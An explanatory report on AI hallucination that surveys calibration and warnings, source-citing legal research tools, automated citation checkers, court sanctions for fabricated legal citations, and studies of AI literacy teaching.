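A confidence figure such as "80% sure" misleads readers unless it is calibrated. But calibration isn't enough, as the earlier example of a model that reports 65% confidence on every question showed. The model also has to express doubt more often about wrong answers than about right ones, and the reader has to see that doubt. Şenol and colleagues found better calibration in newer models, but this doesn't help a user whose chatbot never displays a confidence figure.

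Specificity is the hardest of these to achieve. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) describes a model that is wrong 25% of the time and has a well-calibrated confidence signal. To reduce the error rate to 5% among the answers it still gives, the model has to discard more than half of its valid answers.

Suppose a developer adds a warning to those answers instead of discarding them. Of 100 answers, 75 are right and 25 wrong. If 37 right answers and about 2 wrong ones carry no warning, the error rate among the answers without a warning is near 5%. The other 61 answers carry a warning, but 38 of them, or about 62%, are right and didn't need one.

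The warnings are still informative, because answers with a warning are wrong 38% of the time and answers without one about 5%. But readers are unlikely to see them as informative. A number or several grades of doubt would preserve more information than a single on-or-off warning.

No wording will catch everything, since some confident errors come with no verbal sign of doubt.

### The disappearance of medical disclaimers

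Medical disclaimers became less common in language models' answers while researchers were testing ways to add expressions of doubt. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) put 500 patients' questions to 17 language models, three times each, and counted explicit statements that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice.

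The average share of answers with such a statement fell from 26.3% for 2022 to 12.4% for models from 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 never included one. Across all the models, disclaimers were rarest in answers about medication safety and drug interactions, at 2.5%, where a wrong dose could do immediate harm.

The trend is clear, but its starting point rests on a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. The researchers also used developer interfaces, which omit any standing notice that a chat app displays. Their result for medical images is less certain. They report that the share of responses with disclaimers fell from 19.6% to 1.05%, yet one of the four models from 2025, Gemini 2.0 Flash, included them for 26% to 69% of images, depending on the image type. The unweighted average of the four models' published figures is about 10%.

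Sharma and colleagues did not count advice to see a doctor. Reis and colleagues counted both disclaimers and referrals when they gave 227 real patients' questions to four models in July 2025. Disclaimers such as "I am not a doctor" had nearly vanished, but 97% of the 908 answers indicated that the patient should consult a professional. All four models recommended this more firmly in urgent cases.

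Later models still include disclaimers in some settings. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* tested ten newer systems on low back pain and found health disclaimers in 82.8% of answers to text questions but only 28% of answers about images. ChatGPT 5 Plus, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Grok 4 Expert included them in most text answers but in none of the answers about images.

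How much patients lose when disclaimers are removed depends on how informative the disclaimers were. In *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies*, which used ten fictional eye emergencies, there was almost no linear relationship between the share of DeepSeek R1's answers with a disclaimer and the share that were potentially harmful. Ten cases is a small sample, but a patient could have learned very little about the risk from those disclaimers. A referral that is firmer for more serious symptoms is more useful, though it depends on the patient's condition and not on the chance that the model is wrong.

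### What warnings cost

Expressing doubt about a particular answer can make people trust it less even when it is true. General warnings did not have this effect in the experiment by Nahar and colleagues. In the study by Kim, Liao and colleagues, the impersonal wording cut participants' accuracy on questions the AI got right from 94.8% to 83.1%, while the first-person wording cut it by only 3 or 4 points. When most of the answers flagged as doubtful are right, as in the worked example above, even a small loss on each could add up.

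The same study found little evidence for another worry, that readers will take an answer without a warning as safe. When the AI was wrong but expressed no doubt, participants in the impersonal group were right 32.8% of the time, almost the same as those who never saw any doubt. Those in the first-person group were right 43.6% of the time, which suggests that seeing "I'm not sure" on some answers made people warier of the rest.

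Participants were also less willing to use the system when it expressed doubt in the first person. Their willingness averaged 2.91 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.25 when the system expressed no doubt and 3.36 when the wording was impersonal. This reluctance hardly harms users, since it is reasonable to avoid a search engine that is wrong half the time, but it is a disadvantage for the developer. A company that chose between the two wordings by customer satisfaction would pick the impersonal one, which did less to correct errors.

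Habituation is harder to assess. People may stop noticing a message they see all day, but each of these experiments lasted a single session of 8 or 18 answers, too short to show this. The referrals that Reis and colleagues counted could easily become such a message. They appeared in almost every answer, although the raters had judged that online advice alone would be enough at first for a third of the patients' questions.

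The usual reply to habituation is to save warnings for the answers that need them. Sharma and colleagues want disclaimers that adapt to the seriousness of the case, but they also want one in every medical answer. That rule would be easy to enforce and might help a developer defend itself in court, but it would bring back much of the problem with blanket warnings. Kim, Liao and colleagues advise regulators against blanket requirements on stated uncertainty until there is more research, and ask developers to test their wording on users before release. A regulator could require a developer to show, in a trial with its own users, that a warning leads them to catch more wrong answers without rejecting many more right ones.

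## Verification by sources, automated checks and human review

When an answer carries only a warning, readers have to check it themselves. Developers and institutions can do some of the checking in advance by attaching sources, running software that looks for errors, or having a person review the text. Much of the best evidence on all three methods comes from law, because anyone with a good database can check whether a court case exists, and judges publish their findings.

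### Answers that cite sources

When a chatbot uses retrieval, it can link each claim to a page that the software fetched. The reader can then check whether the page exists and whether it supports the claim. Retrieval mostly ensures that the page exists, because the link comes from a real document, but it gives much less assurance that the page supports the claim, because the model still writes the claim.

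For *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) put 202 legal questions to three commercial research tools in spring 2024. They registered the questions before the tests, so they could not pick ones the tools got wrong. An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it, so the figures include ordinary errors as well as inventions. "Incomplete" answers were refusals or answers without citations. The last column is calculated from the others.

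| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | About 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | About 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | About 20% | 62% | About 17% | About 46% |

Lexis+ AI, Ask Practical Law AI and the Westlaw tool all hallucinated less often than GPT-4 working without documents. Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated no more often than Lexis+ AI, but only because it rarely gave a complete answer. Ask Practical Law AI and the Westlaw tool answered fewer questions than GPT-4, and their answers were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's.

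LexisNexis had advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". That was true only in that the links led to real documents. When asked about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, Lexis+ AI cited a real case that another judge had decided. The Westlaw tool cited a California decision, *Doo v. Packwood*, as finding a restriction on land use potentially unenforceable, when the appeal court had reversed that finding. A lawyer who clicked on either link would find a real case and might not check whether it supported the tool's answer.

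The Westlaw tool also sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software generated the sentence first and then suppressed citations to cases marked as bad law. If so, a safety feature removed the citations for the claims that most needed checking.

Studies in other fields found the same weakness. SourceCheckup, a program that Kevin Wu and colleagues described in 2025, splits medical answers into single statements and compares each with its cited source. They ran it on seven models' answers to 800 questions. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of the answers were not fully supported by the sources they cited. GPT-4o with web search did best, but about 30% of its statements still lacked support.

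For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists from 22 public broadcasters rate more than 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news. The journalists found serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, in 31% of the answers and major inaccuracies in 20%.

All three studies tested products that their makers have since replaced, so the percentages are weak evidence about current tools. The problem persists, however. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes new tests in which even the strongest models sometimes relied on court decisions that a later ruling had set aside. In April 2026, a US federal appeals court dealt with a lawyer who had used Westlaw's CoCounsel. According to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, the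 court warned that the risk remains even with tools from trusted legal providers.

### Checking a model against itself

Software can check for hallucinations without an outside source by asking the model the same question several times and comparing the answers. The answers should vary more when the model has no firm basis for them. SelfCheckGPT, one of the methods Kim and colleagues tested, relies on this idea.

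The program has to compare meanings because a model often changes its wording when it answers the same question again. In one of Kim and colleagues' tests, Llama's answers were worded identically only 34% of the time, but the verdict on its answers was the same 85% of the time.

Suppose a program checks the example of the library with four branches by collecting ten answers, grouping those that mean the same, and calculating the entropy of the groups. Entropy is −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is each group's share of the answers. It is zero when all the answers agree and rises as they spread across groups. The program flags any entropy above 1 bit.

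| What the model is doing | Ten answers | Entropy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | "Six" 4 times, "four" 3, "nine" 2, "three" 1 | 1.85 bits | Flagged |
| Recalling the right number | "Four" 9 times, "five" once | 0.47 bits | Passes |
| Repeating an invention | "Six" 10 times | 0 bits | Passes |

The repeated invention gets the best score of the three because the program measures only how consistently the model gives an answer. A misprint that the model learned in training would pass for the same reason. Lowering the temperature makes the check less reliable because it reduces the variation that the program measures.

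This fits the earlier finding that detectors based on uncertainty missed half of the confabulations that models still produced when invited to say "I don't know". Asking a second model helps only if the two make different mistakes, and models trained on the same web pages may make some of the same ones. The method is also fairly expensive, since generating ten answers costs about ten times as much as generating one.

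### Checking claims against a database

Checking an answer against an outside record can catch an invention even when the model repeats it consistently. A checking program divides the answer into claims and looks for evidence on each one. *When Citations Mislead?* (2026) provides 3,396 claims about court decisions for testing such programs, and labels each claim supported, refuted or not found. About a quarter are labelled not found, including plausible details, such as the length of a prison sentence, that the decision never mentions. A program that could only answer "true" or "false" would have to guess about these.

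A legal citation can be wrong in several places, and each needs a different check. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) took 1,000 excerpts from appeal briefs that lawyers filed before 2022 and inserted errors into half of them. They added 300 AI-written summaries of what a case decided, most of them wrong. Five language models with access to web search and CourtListener, a free database of US court opinions, then checked a test set of 390 items. The last column shows the share of errors that GPT-5 found.

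| Error | What the program must see | Found by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| The case does not exist | An index of cases | Over 80% |
| The name and the reference belong to different cases | An index of cases | Over 80% |
| The page number is wrong | The opinion with its official page numbers | 52.8% |
| The quotation is altered | The text of the opinion | 95.2% |
| The case does not support the point | The text, and an understanding of it | 83.2% |

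Page numbers were hard for a mundane reason. Many free copies of opinions lack the official numbering, which originated with commercial publishers.

Overall, GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors, but only 40.8% of the passages it flagged were wrong. At that rate, it would raise roughly 120 false alarms for every 100 errors in the text. Claude Opus 4.8, running in Anthropic's Claude Code software, found 62.8% of the errors, and 76.1% of its flags were right, so it would raise about 20 false alarms per 100 errors.

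False alarms would be a bigger problem in practice, because a quarter of the citations in the full collection contained an error and few real briefs have that many. Assuming that proportion, Claude wrongly flagged about 6% of the sound citations, though this estimate is rough because one citation can contain several passages that a program might flag. In a brief with 99 sound citations and one fake, it would raise about six false alarms and have a 63% chance of catching the fake, so a clerk who used it would spend most of the time checking sound citations.

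Some false alarms come from gaps in the database. The test set contained 132 correct citations that a CourtListener lookup did not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them as hallucinations, while GPT-5, which more often searched elsewhere first, flagged 25%. These errors most affect people who cite real but obscure cases, which are the most likely to be missing.

Legal databases can also contain fabricated cases. In 2023 a New York judge attached a fake opinion to a ruling as a warning. Westlaw and Lexis both imported its text and added links to its citations, some of which led to other fake cases. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), the companies removed the text within a few days. In March 2026 the newspaper La Presse reported that a Quebec court decision appeared to cite fictitious cases, though according to National Magazine, nobody has established whether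 AI was responsible.

### Lawyers as the last check

Courts expect people to catch the errors that software misses. A lawyer who signs a filing is responsible for its contents, whichever tool produced them. Opposing lawyers and the judge's staff also check the filing.

In *Mata v. Avianca*, the case that made the problem of fake citations famous, two lawyers filed a brief opposing an airline's motion to dismiss an injury claim. The brief cited at least six nonexistent decisions, all written by ChatGPT. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the cases, the two lawyers supplied copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 the judge fined them and their firm $5,000 and made them write to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* records that the judge punished them more for standing by the fake cases than for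 first citing them.

The leading English ruling is *Ayinde v Haringey*, from June 2025. A homeless man had challenged a London council's failure to house him, and his barrister's written argument cited five cases that did not exist. The council's lawyers could not find the cases and asked for copies, but the law centre representing the man treated them as minor citation errors. A judge ordered the barrister and the law centre to pay £2,000 each towards the wasted costs, then sent the case to a senior court that oversees lawyers' conduct.

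The barrister denied using AI. The senior court concluded that she had either included fake cases deliberately or used AI and lied about it. It found sufficient grounds for contempt proceedings but did not start them, partly because she was very junior.

The court heard a second case at the same time, an £89 million claim against Qatar National Bank. Of the 45 citations in the papers, 18 were to cases that did not exist. The solicitor had relied on legal research that the client had done with AI tools, and had not checked it.

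The court referred the lawyers in both cases to their regulators. It said that written guidance alone was not enough, that the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers had to take practical steps, and that the worst cases could go to the police. Five months later, in *Munir*, an immigration tribunal found that a lawyer's filing cited one fabricated case and misrepresented four others. Charlotin lists the outcome as another referral.

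Courts in the United States have responded in different ways:

- In late May 2026 Florida's Supreme Court amended the state's court rules so that filings must verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited".
- The federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, considered making lawyers certify how they had used AI but decided against it.
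- In June 2026 the appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, on the West Coast, fined two lawyers $2,500 each, suspended them from practising before it for six months and made their firm certify its filings for two years.
- The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 tells managing lawyers to set clear policies on AI. It leaves the amount of checking to depend on the tool and the task.

Florida's wording is the most useful of these because it names what the lawyer has to check. A rule that only requires lawyers to disclose their use of AI has the same weakness as any origin label, since lawyers would make the same disclosure whether their citations were real or invented.

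Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026) reports a proposal to have everyone attach copies of the unpublished cases they cite. That would help a busy judge, but the lawyers in *Mata* supplied copies of invented cases, so the copies would have to come from a database that the other side could also consult.

### What a citation search misses

Lawyers can meet their most basic duty by looking up each case, but that check misses the harder errors. In a Delaware dispute over legal fees in January 2026, the defendants complained that a brief contained invented quotations. The other side's lawyer admitted using AI and filed a corrected version the next day. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the correction removed the quotation marks but left the false descriptions of the cases in place. An Oregon court called it a cover-up when lawyers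 similarly deleted fake cases from a filing but kept the statements of law that relied on them.

A search for cases also doesn't catch invented facts. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* reports that ChatGPT made up police testimony in a murder appeal. Finding that kind of error requires someone who has read the trial record.

People sometimes skip the check because they think the software has done it. Outside lawyers for the insurer State Farm admitted that invented authorities had appeared across eight filings. *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers* (Brinsa) reports that the lawyer responsible believed the AI platform was connected to the firm's Westlaw subscription and checked its own citations. Courts cannot always rely on the opposing side to catch such errors either. *Judge kicks lawyers off cases are finding out both were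 using AI* (Amir, 2026) reports that a judge removed the lawyers on both sides of one case.

Careful experts disagree about some answers. In the study by Magesh and colleagues, a second assessor re-marked 48 answers using the written criteria and reached the same verdict on 85% of them, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.77. That is good agreement for such complex material, but it suggests that a reviewer who reads every source will still make some debatable judgements.

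### Have sanctions reduced the number of cases?

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. It had 2,334 cases in late November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). The figures for the first three quarters of 2026 were 462, 435 and 376, with 117 by then in the fourth.

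This apparent modest fall may disappear as more cases are added, because Charlotin often learns of decisions late. The 2026 figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from earlier years. The database had about 712 cases when Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported on it in late December. If the quarterly figures cover the whole database, around 230 older cases were added after that report. The third quarter would match the first with 86 late additions.

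US entries involving lawyers, whom sanctions should deter most, rose from 207 for 2025 to 361 for 2026 up to 12 October, according to Vaquill's count. People representing themselves account for more of the US total, with 885 entries against 587 for lawyers.

If the recent fall is real, sanctions may not be the cause. Charlotin mostly credits better models and tools. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson had been more pessimistic in June. They gave the same 92 prompts for legal documents to eight versions of ChatGPT, each of which had been the default for free users. The GPT-3.5 versions hallucinated about 25% of their citations. The rate fell to 1.23% for a GPT-4o version from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. Both accounts could be right, because the experiment ended before the 2026 models came out.

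Two cases show how weak the deterrent can be. An Alabama judge pointed out that a lawyer had promised a court not to cite invented cases again and then cited more at the end of the next sentence, according to Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them*. In a New York appeal with 23 fake citations, many of them filed after a warning, the lawyer argued that 90% of the citations were accurate. The court still imposed a $5,000 penalty for the hallucinations, NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage* reports.

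The largest penalty for a US lawyer was about $110,000, but the median among entries with a dollar figure was $3,000. Only 116 of the 587 lawyer entries record a professional sanction. Some judges say they would have been more lenient if the lawyer had admitted the mistake. This gives lawyers a reason to confess quickly, but may give them less reason to check beforehand.

The database cannot show how often AI-assisted filings contain hallucinations. In *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, Clio, which sells software to law firms, compared 955 US cases with the roughly 40 million filed since 2023 and got a rate of about one in 41,000. The calculation omits errors that nobody caught and includes cases in which nobody used AI. A fall in the count could also mean that errors have become harder to spot. According to Calvert's *A Ceaseless Struggle* (2026), the Fifth Circuit said in February that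 the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or false statements of law.

Better data would require someone to read every case cited in a random sample of filings. Until a court or university pays for that, nobody can say with much confidence whether sanctions work.

### Invented references in science

Invented references also appear in scientific papers, and peer reviewers do not reliably catch them. In January 2026 the AI-detection company GPTZero reported finding about 100 in some 50 papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Those papers made up roughly 1% of the ones it scanned. The organisers replied that a wrong reference does not necessarily invalidate a paper's content.

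They have a point, because an experiment can be sound even if its bibliography is not, whereas a legal argument often depends on the case it cites. But an invented reference suggests that nobody read the work it was supposed to describe, and a review article with many of them is worth very little. Penalties can be severe. In 2025 Springer Nature announced the retraction of a machine-learning textbook after the news site Retraction Watch checked 18 of its references and found that two thirds either did not exist or contained substantial errors.

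### When checking takes as long as the work

An AI-generated draft saves time only if writing the request, editing the result and checking it together take less time than doing the job unaided. Suppose a lawyer needs six hours to research and write an argument with 20 citations. With AI, drafting and editing take one hour.

| Check on each citation | Time spent checking | Total time | Time saved |
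|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 1 hour | 5 hours |
| Look up whether the case exists (1 minute) | 20 minutes | 1 hour 20 minutes | 4 hours 40 minutes |
| Read the relevant passage (10 minutes) | 3 hours 20 minutes | 4 hours 20 minutes | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| Read most of the case (15 minutes) | 5 hours | 6 hours | None |

The quick lookup keeps most of the saving and would have caught the fake cases in *Mata* and *Ayinde*, but it would have missed the reversed ruling in *Doo v. Packwood*. Reading the passages takes three hours longer than the lookup, which costs $900 at an assumed rate of $300 an hour. With a median penalty of $3,000, the extra reading pays for itself only if skipping it carries at least a 30% chance of a fine. Counting the risk of a suspension, a lost client or a newspaper story would lower that threshold, but a busy lawyer may not expect any of them.

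Spot checks are a poor compromise when errors are few. If two of 20 citations are bad, a lawyer who checks five at random has a 55% chance of missing both.

There is little direct evidence on how often people check AI output. In the medical experiment described in the previous section, people who saw AI answers that expressed no doubt searched the web far less often than people without AI. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson found in court records that lawyers who had to explain fake citations to a judge have blamed a lack of time.

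Checking citations also takes more work as models improve. Newer versions of ChatGPT put more citations into each document and cite less familiar cases. The median case that GPT-3.5 cited had more than 500 citations from other sources, compared with as few as 105 for GPT-4o. A lawyer may recognise a landmark decision but has to look up an obscure one. If the filer doesn't check the citations, the opposing side and the court have to, and they gain nothing from the time the filer saved.

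Automated checks could shorten the work, but they can take many steps. GPT-5 averaged 15.3 steps on excerpts that typically contained two citations, and it reached its 30-step limit on 29.5% of the test items. At that rate, checking the longest brief that Liu, Stammbach and Henderson collected, which had more than 1,000 citations, would take several thousand steps. Automated checkers can also apply outside knowledge where none is needed. Kim and colleagues found that methods relying on outside knowledge flagged different kinds of error at similar rates, including errors that rewording could have fixed.

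Cheaper access to the law would help everyone who has to check case citations. Commercial research services can charge up to $100 for a search, which many people who represent themselves can't afford. A Canadian tribunal could reasonably observe that checking a case takes "a simple search", because the free CanLII database covers courts across the country. American courts can't assume that yet. In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson therefore propose free access to official versions of opinions, and software that screens documents at or before filing, while the person responsible can still correct them.

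## User education and the limits of AI literacy

A free case database protects only the people who think to use it. Education aims to build that habit. Teachers and regulators speak of "AI literacy", the knowledge and skills people need to use AI systems sensibly. For hallucination, it comes down to four changes in what users know and do:

- They know that a chatbot can invent an answer and state it as fluently as a true one.
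- They recognise questions where an invention is likely or dangerous, such as a request for an obscure reference or a drug dose.
- They word questions so that the chatbot can decline, for instance by adding "say so if you don't know".
- They check an answer against another source before they rely on it.

Rewording a question takes the user the least effort, and Kim and colleagues' experiment suggests that it can work. It may help less when the question contains a mistake. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes a test in which Omar and colleagues planted one false detail, such as a laboratory value, in each of 300 clinical cases. On average, six models elaborated on the false detail in 66% of their answers, and a prompt designed to prevent this reduced the figure only to 44%.

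### The literacy duty in Article 4

In February 2025, Article 4 of the EU AI Act began requiring providers and deployers of AI systems to do their best to ensure sufficient AI literacy among their staff and anyone else operating the systems for them.

The European Commission later proposed removing this duty and having the Commission and member states encourage literacy instead. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, reports that the European Parliament rejected the removal in March 2026 and proposed a softer duty, which the final text follows almost word for word.

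That version has been in force since 27 July 2026. Providers and deployers must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" among the same people, but they do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The European Union explains in the preamble to the amendment that strict obligations did not suit every organisation and were a burden, especially on smaller companies. The Commission has to publish practical examples of how to comply.

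The old wording at least allowed a regulator to ask whether employees knew enough. An employer could arguably comply with the new wording by running a short course on hallucination, even if nobody checked an AI answer afterwards.

A bigger limitation is that the duty doesn't cover the general public, because the Act's definition of a deployer excludes anyone using AI for a personal, non-professional activity. The website 9am.works points out that a freelancer who drafts a client's proposal with an AI assistant does count as a deployer. A hospital has to support its nurses' AI literacy, but Article 4 doesn't require anyone to teach a patient who asks a chatbot a medical question at home. According to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, Parliament's amendments would have had the Commission and member states support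 literacy in the wider population, but the final Article 4 does not include this.

### Trials of teaching

Schools can reach some of the people whom Article 4 leaves out. *ChatGPT-5 in Secondary Education* (2025) describes a programme for Greek high-school students that explicitly covers hallucination, and examines how the students respond to it. The study also uses questionnaires to measure students' attitudes to AI and anxiety about it. Attitudes are worth knowing, but to find out whether teaching protects anyone, researchers need to give people wrong answers and see what they do.

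In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) tested a short AI literacy intervention on 36 Estonian students in their last year of school. They randomly assigned 19 to read a text on how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it, with screenshots of real hallucinations. The other 17 read only a general introduction. All 36 then got eight maths puzzles with solutions suggested by ChatGPT, four of which were wrong.

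| | Read about limitations | Read the introduction only |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a wrong suggestion | 48.7% | 55.9% |
| Rejected a right suggestion | 36.8% | 19.1% |

The small drop in accepted errors could easily be due to chance, but the rise in rejected correct answers was statistically significant. Overall, the students who read the longer text made the right choice about 57% of the time, against 62.5% for the others. The gap would be larger if the same rates held with a chatbot that was right 90 times out of 100. Students who read the longer text would then choose correctly about 62 times, and the others about 77.

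The sample was too small to show that such a text has no benefit. Based on the published figures, the true effect on accepted errors could plausibly range from a fall of 27 percentage points to a rise of 13. Puppart and Aru also cite earlier work by Morrill and Noetel, in which a five-minute text reduced both kinds of mistake. And the errors in the Estonian puzzles were faulty reasoning, which a student can find by working through the steps, but an invented court case has no steps to check.

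Spotting an error also did not guarantee a right answer. Students rejected wrong suggestions 69 times but solved the puzzle themselves in only 22 of those cases.

A German experiment suggests something similar. TRR 318, a research centre that studies explanations in AI, reports work by Peters and Scharlau in which people classified geometric shapes with help from an AI whose advice got worse over time. Urging them to be sceptical did not improve their performance and tended to make it worse.

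Practice may work better than reading. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) tested a two-hour workshop at a French middle school. Pupils aged 13 to 15 learned why language models give wrong answers, then practised judging replies and improving prompts. Two days later, 76 of them and 40 pupils who had not attended used a chatbot to solve six science problems. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of the prompts left out information the chatbot needed.

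| | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted an incomplete prompt | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting one | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Average score out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

The pupils who attended the workshop were also better at judging whether the chatbot's replies were correct. The gain in scores was modest, and classes were assigned by timetable rather than at random. Another 27 pupils attended but missed the test, so those who took it may have been more diligent than average. Clerc and colleagues did not examine whether pupils checked facts against outside sources, a habit that would catch most fabrications.

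Another approach is to teach people which questions to avoid. In *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, Ayre, Taba and colleagues (2025) report a randomised trial with Australian adults who had used ChatGPT and had no university education. Some watched a short animation about asking ChatGPT health questions, some saw a set of images, and a control group saw neither. Among the 592 people analysed, the intention to ask ChatGPT riskier health questions averaged 2.42 on a five-point scale after the animation, 2.69 after the images and 3.12 in the control group. Intentions to ask lower-risk questions did not change. This result is more encouraging than the Estonian one, where teaching made people reject good answers as well as bad ones.

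### Knowledge, intentions and behaviour

People who intend to avoid a question may still ask it when they are worried about a symptom late at night. The studies measured different things, and improvement on one measure did not reliably go with improvement on another. The table also includes *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026), which analysed students' own accounts.

| Study | What people knew | What they reported | What they did |
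|---|---|---|---|
| Puppart and Aru | Not tested | Better understanding of how ChatGPT works and how to use it | Accepted errors about as often, rejected more right answers |
| Clerc and colleagues | Not tested | Almost no change in views of AI | Accepted fewer incomplete prompts, asked more follow-up questions |
| Ayre and colleagues | More about ChatGPT | Less trust, less intention to ask risky questions | Not measured |
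| *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* | Often an incomplete idea of hallucination | Reliance on intuition instead of systematic checks | Not measured |

In the French study, pupils' answers to questionnaires about AI and about their own thinking barely correlated with their scores (0.01 and 0.04). A school that evaluated its course by asking pupils how much they had learned could therefore easily misjudge it, as could an employer who surveyed staff to show that its training complied with Article 4.

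None of this shows whether a lesson lasts, because Puppart and Aru tested their students in the same session and Clerc and colleagues waited only two days.

### Overestimating one's own understanding

Users can also misjudge their own understanding. In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil demonstrated a form of the "knowledge illusion" that they called the illusion of explanatory depth. They asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. When people rated themselves again after writing a step-by-step explanation, their ratings fell. The illusion was much weaker for facts, procedures and the plots of films, perhaps because people find out quickly when they can't name a capital city.

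Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Keil extended the idea to the internet in 2015. People who had just searched online for explanations gave higher ratings of their ability to answer unrelated questions without help than people who had not searched. They did so even when their searches turned up nothing useful. Fisher and colleagues concluded that people mistake access to information for knowledge of their own.

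A chatbot could strengthen the effect because it gives a finished explanation, with no list of pages to remind the reader that other people wrote it. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) cites several studies in which relying on outside systems inflated people's sense of what they knew.

The best-known experiment with a chatbot measured how well people judge their own results when AI helps them. In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) had 246 people use ChatGPT to solve 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test. On average, participants got 13 right but thought they had got 16.5. A second study with 452 people had similar results. According to Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, participants could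 earn extra money for judging their performance accurately, and most rarely sent ChatGPT more than one prompt per problem.

People overestimate themselves on these problems even without AI. Fernandes and colleagues compared their participants with 3,543 people from an earlier study who had worked unaided, and estimated that the overestimation was about twice as large with ChatGPT.

The finding that drew most attention, that higher AI literacy went with worse self-assessment, is weaker than it sounds. Of the three parts of the literacy scale, only technical understanding had a statistically significant link with overestimation, and the correlation of 0.21 accounted for about 4% of the variation between people. Participants also rated their own literacy, so those who overrated their knowledge of AI may also have overrated their test scores. The result is a good reason to doubt that technical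 knowledge protects people from overconfidence, but it doesn't show that teaching them about AI makes them overconfident.

Overconfidence does not appear in every experiment. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people predicted their scores on a six-question final test. Every group underestimated its scores. The average gap was 0.53 points for people who had used AI without further support and 0.93 points for people who had not used AI. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

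Another experiment suggests that a chatbot can make its users less willing to say "I don't know". The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes a study in which researchers deliberately gave people a model that was usually wrong on the test questions. Without AI, participants admitted ignorance 44% of the time and answered correctly 27% of the time. With it, the figures were 3% and 9%. If all the other answers were wrong, wrong answers rose from 29% to 88%. Paying people for good answers helped a little, raising admissions of ignorance to 8% and accuracy to 16%. A model this inaccurate makes the harm look larger than it would be with a current chatbot, but the model's reliability clearly wasn't the reason participants admitted ignorance less often.

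### Who carries the burden

A common objection to user education is that it leaves the job of catching fabrications to the people least able to do it. People usually ask a chatbot about a subject because they don't know much about it. *Fostering effective hybrid human-LLM reasoning and decision making* calls this a paradox, since a person would already need the right answer to reliably avoid being misled.

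That overstates the problem a little, because even a reader who knows no law can become suspicious after searching for a cited court case and not finding it. But the search takes time, access to a suitable database and some idea of where to look, and people with little education or money tend to have less of all three.

Expertise doesn't remove the difficulty either. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* argues that even trained doctors may miss plausible fabrications. The experiment with false clinical details is only indirect evidence for this, because it tested models, not doctors.

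The Australian trial is the best answer to the objection so far, because it changed the intentions of adults without a university education. The teaching material, Sydney Health Literacy Lab's *What's the best way to use ChatGPT for health questions?*, explains that users can ask ChatGPT to put information from a trusted source into simple terms but should not ask it for a diagnosis. This rule is easier to follow than detecting a false statement, because people can apply it before seeing any answer. It is less useful to someone who has no doctor to ask instead.

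Defenders of education can also reply that in some uses there is nobody but the user to check the output. When someone at home asks a chatbot whether two medicines are safe together, no colleague or editor sees the answer before they act on it. By contrast, opposing counsel or a judge can still catch an invented citation in a lawyer's filing, and the judge can impose a fine.

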